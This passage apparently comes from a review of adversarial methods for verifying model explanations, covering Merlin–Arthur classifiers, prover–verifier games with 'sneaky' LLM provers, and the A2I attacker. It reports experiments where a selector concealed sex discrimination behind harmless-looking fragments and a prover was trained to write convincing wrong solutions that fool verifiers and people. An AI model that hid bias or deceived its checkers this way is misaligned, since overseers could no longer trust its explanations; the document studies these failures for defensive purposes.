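Here $\epsilon_c$ is how often Arthur fails to give the right class when shown Merlin's fragments, and $\epsilon_s$ is how often Morgana fools Arthur, each measured on the class where it is higher. $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. If $\epsilon_c$ is 5%, $\epsilon_s$ is 2%, and $\alpha$, $\kappa$ and $B$ are all 1, the average precision is at least 93%.

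The relative success rate, $\alpha$, is Morgana's success rate divided by Merlin's, measured only on inputs where Morgana could, in principle, use one of Merlin's successful fragments against Arthur. Morgana therefore only has to be about as good as Merlin, not perfect.

The remaining quantity, $\kappa$, describes a property of the data that can protect a code even from a perfect Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of fish and fruit. One class has six pictures of a single fish, each a different one, and one picture of six different fruits. The other class has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture of all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so each has a precision of 50%. Yet if Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur classifies 12 of the 14 pictures correctly, and Morgana can fool him only on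 the two pictures that show six objects. Here $\kappa$ is 6 and the formula guarantees a precision of only 36%, which is too low to suggest that the code is evidence of the class.

Nobody can yet confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is, and conjecture that Merlin would have trouble finding such a code even if one existed. The theorem also assumes two classes and exactly one correct class for each input. In their tests on pairs of digits, the measured precision never fell below the calculated bound, but for very small fragments the bound was much too low to be useful.

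They also tried to make the system hide a bias. Using census records, they trained it to accept only men and penalized Merlin if the fragment revealed the person's sex. When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the discrimination continued behind harmless-looking explanations. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin revealed the person's sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped Merlin from revealing it, but accuracy then fell to 45% and the system no longer discriminated.

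The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the records because both are strongly correlated with sex. With these fields included, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. Morgana prevents the selector from inventing codes, but not from using correlations already in the data. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the method to concept-based encodings, and its guarantees still depend on $\kappa$ and on Morgana's relative strength.

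### Written solutions and human checkers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied a similar game to language models at OpenAI. A prover wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller verifier judged whether they were correct. The prover's instructions told it to be either helpful, with a correct and convincing solution, or sneaky, with a wrong but convincing one. Each round had two steps:

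1. Train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and all earlier provers.
2. Train the prover in both roles against that verifier, starting again from the original model.

A program supplied the labels by comparing each final answer with the known one.

The researchers also gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible, and the contractors grew slower and less accurate. When they trained it with the game instead, the contractors' accuracy on helpful solutions rose from round to round. By the end, it matched their accuracy on the starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved more problems. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes the result as text that is easier for humans to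 evaluate, which is true compared with training for correct answers alone, but not compared with the starting model.

This clarity reduced the prover's accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss a legibility tax. They also found that people had more difficulty judging the sneaky solutions from later rounds, but this result comes from a flawed pilot whose ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

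Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss by dividing the prover's work between a solver and a translator. They train the solver only for correctness, then train the translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. A sneaky translator tries to argue convincingly for wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may explain much of the gap. They used small models and did not test the solutions on people.

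Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the solver's final answer, so the translator may give an entirely different argument from the solver's. Such a translation is fine for checking the answer, but it doesn't faithfully explain how the solver found it.

The verifier also needs to know enough about the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has a prover and a verifier discuss answers without training either model. The verdicts helped separate reliable answers from unreliable ones on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, they were close to chance because the verifier lacked the necessary knowledge.

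### Can the adversary create a shortcut?

An adversary changes the training data, so it could create a new shortcut while removing an old one. This happened in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. Helpful solutions were mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier could score well by recognising each role's style without checking any mathematics. By the end of the first round, a very small network could tell the two styles apart almost perfectly.

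The choice of reward mattered a lot. In the main experiment, the prover was penalized for any solution less convincing than average, whatever its answer. The styles became more alike over the rounds, and by the last one the small network's accuracy at telling them apart was close to chance. An alternative reward prioritized giving the right kind of answer for the role over being convincing. With that reward, the styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

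Selector–predictor systems can develop shortcuts without an adversary. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the selector can create them even in clean data, where irrelevant words have no relation to the label. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative hotel reviews, and an untrained selector happens to pick "We" from 60 of the positive ones and 40 of the negative ones. Since 60% of the "We" selections come from positive reviews, the predictor learns to associate the word with a positive label. This rewards the selector for picking "We" from even more positive reviews.

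Liu and colleagues' first piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. They trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, and a predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on them. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they conclude that the fragments contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did not reach 95% on new reviews, so it may have memorised its training examples. The fragments were also out-of-distribution for the predictor trained on full reviews, which could have lowered its score.

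The proposed remedy, A2I, adds an attacker that picks a fragment to make the predictor give the wrong label. The predictor is trained to output ½ on the attacker's fragments, which is the same penalty as in outlier exposure, except that an adversary supplies the outliers. Against an ordinary system, the attacker succeeded very often, which is better evidence that the predictor relied on shortcuts. With A2I, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%. The predictor has no "don't know" option, so guessing on these fragments would give roughly this rate.

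The attacker could also do harm by picking genuine evidence, such as a complaint in a mostly positive review. Liu and colleagues prove that this does limited damage if positive phrases are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, half of a phrase's training examples have a target of 1 and half a target of ½, so the predictor's best output is 0.75, which still means "positive".

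The same arithmetic applies to a code, however. If the selector sends "We" from every positive review and the attacker sends it from every negative one, the predictor's best output on "We" is also 0.75, which still gives the right answer. The loss is then 0.29, whereas it can fall to 0 with "loved", which never appears in a negative review. A2I therefore favours clear evidence over a code but doesn't rule a code out. The predictor might also learn to recognise the attacker's style, as Kirchner and colleagues' verifier could with the sneaky prover, and remain confident in the selector's code.

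The results suggest that the attacker removed more shortcuts than it created. Liu and colleagues used the F1 score to compare the selected words with those people had marked as relevant. Adding A2I to the ordinary system raised the score in all nine tests on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points, and in all three on hotel reviews, by 4.6 to 13.6 points. Each of these text results comes from a single training run.

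### What remains if the adversary is weak

A weak search can make any of these systems look safe. The table compares their guarantees, with REAL-X as a method that has no adversary:

| Method | With an adversary as strong as the theory requires | With a weak adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Complement predictor | The selection contains the evidence, and the leftover words are less useful | The selector can leave evidence out without a penalty |
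| Merlin–Arthur classifier | The precision of Merlin's fragments has a known minimum | The formula still holds, but only with the true value of $\alpha$ |
| A2I | The attacker can find any irrelevant pattern that the predictor uses | The predictor can keep using patterns that the attacker misses |
| Prover–verifier game | The verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects all wrong ones | The verifier may accept kinds of error that it never met in training |
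| REAL-X | No adversary | The predictor can't learn the selector's code, but it may still misjudge unusual fragments |

In the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, the verifier's strength also affected how robust it became. Until the fourth round, attackers could fool a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. After the initial round, none of their attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier ten times larger. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes.

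The Merlin–Arthur formula can give a misleading guarantee when the adversary is weaker than assumed. Suppose Merlin uses the hotel code and Arthur accepts it. A competent Morgana could then fool Arthur on every review, but a weak one fools him on only 2%. The true value of $\alpha$ is therefore 0.02, and with $\kappa$ and $B$ equal to 1, the formula correctly guarantees a precision of only 50%. An auditor who wrongly assumed that Morgana was as capable as Merlin would set $\alpha$ to 1 and certify a precision of 98% for words that explain nothing.

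Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that auditors use their own Morgana, which needs as much computing power as the Merlin it is checking. For a census record with 14 attributes, Morgana can try all 3,432 possible sets of seven, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate $\alpha$. For photographs and other high-dimensional data, an exhaustive search isn't feasible.
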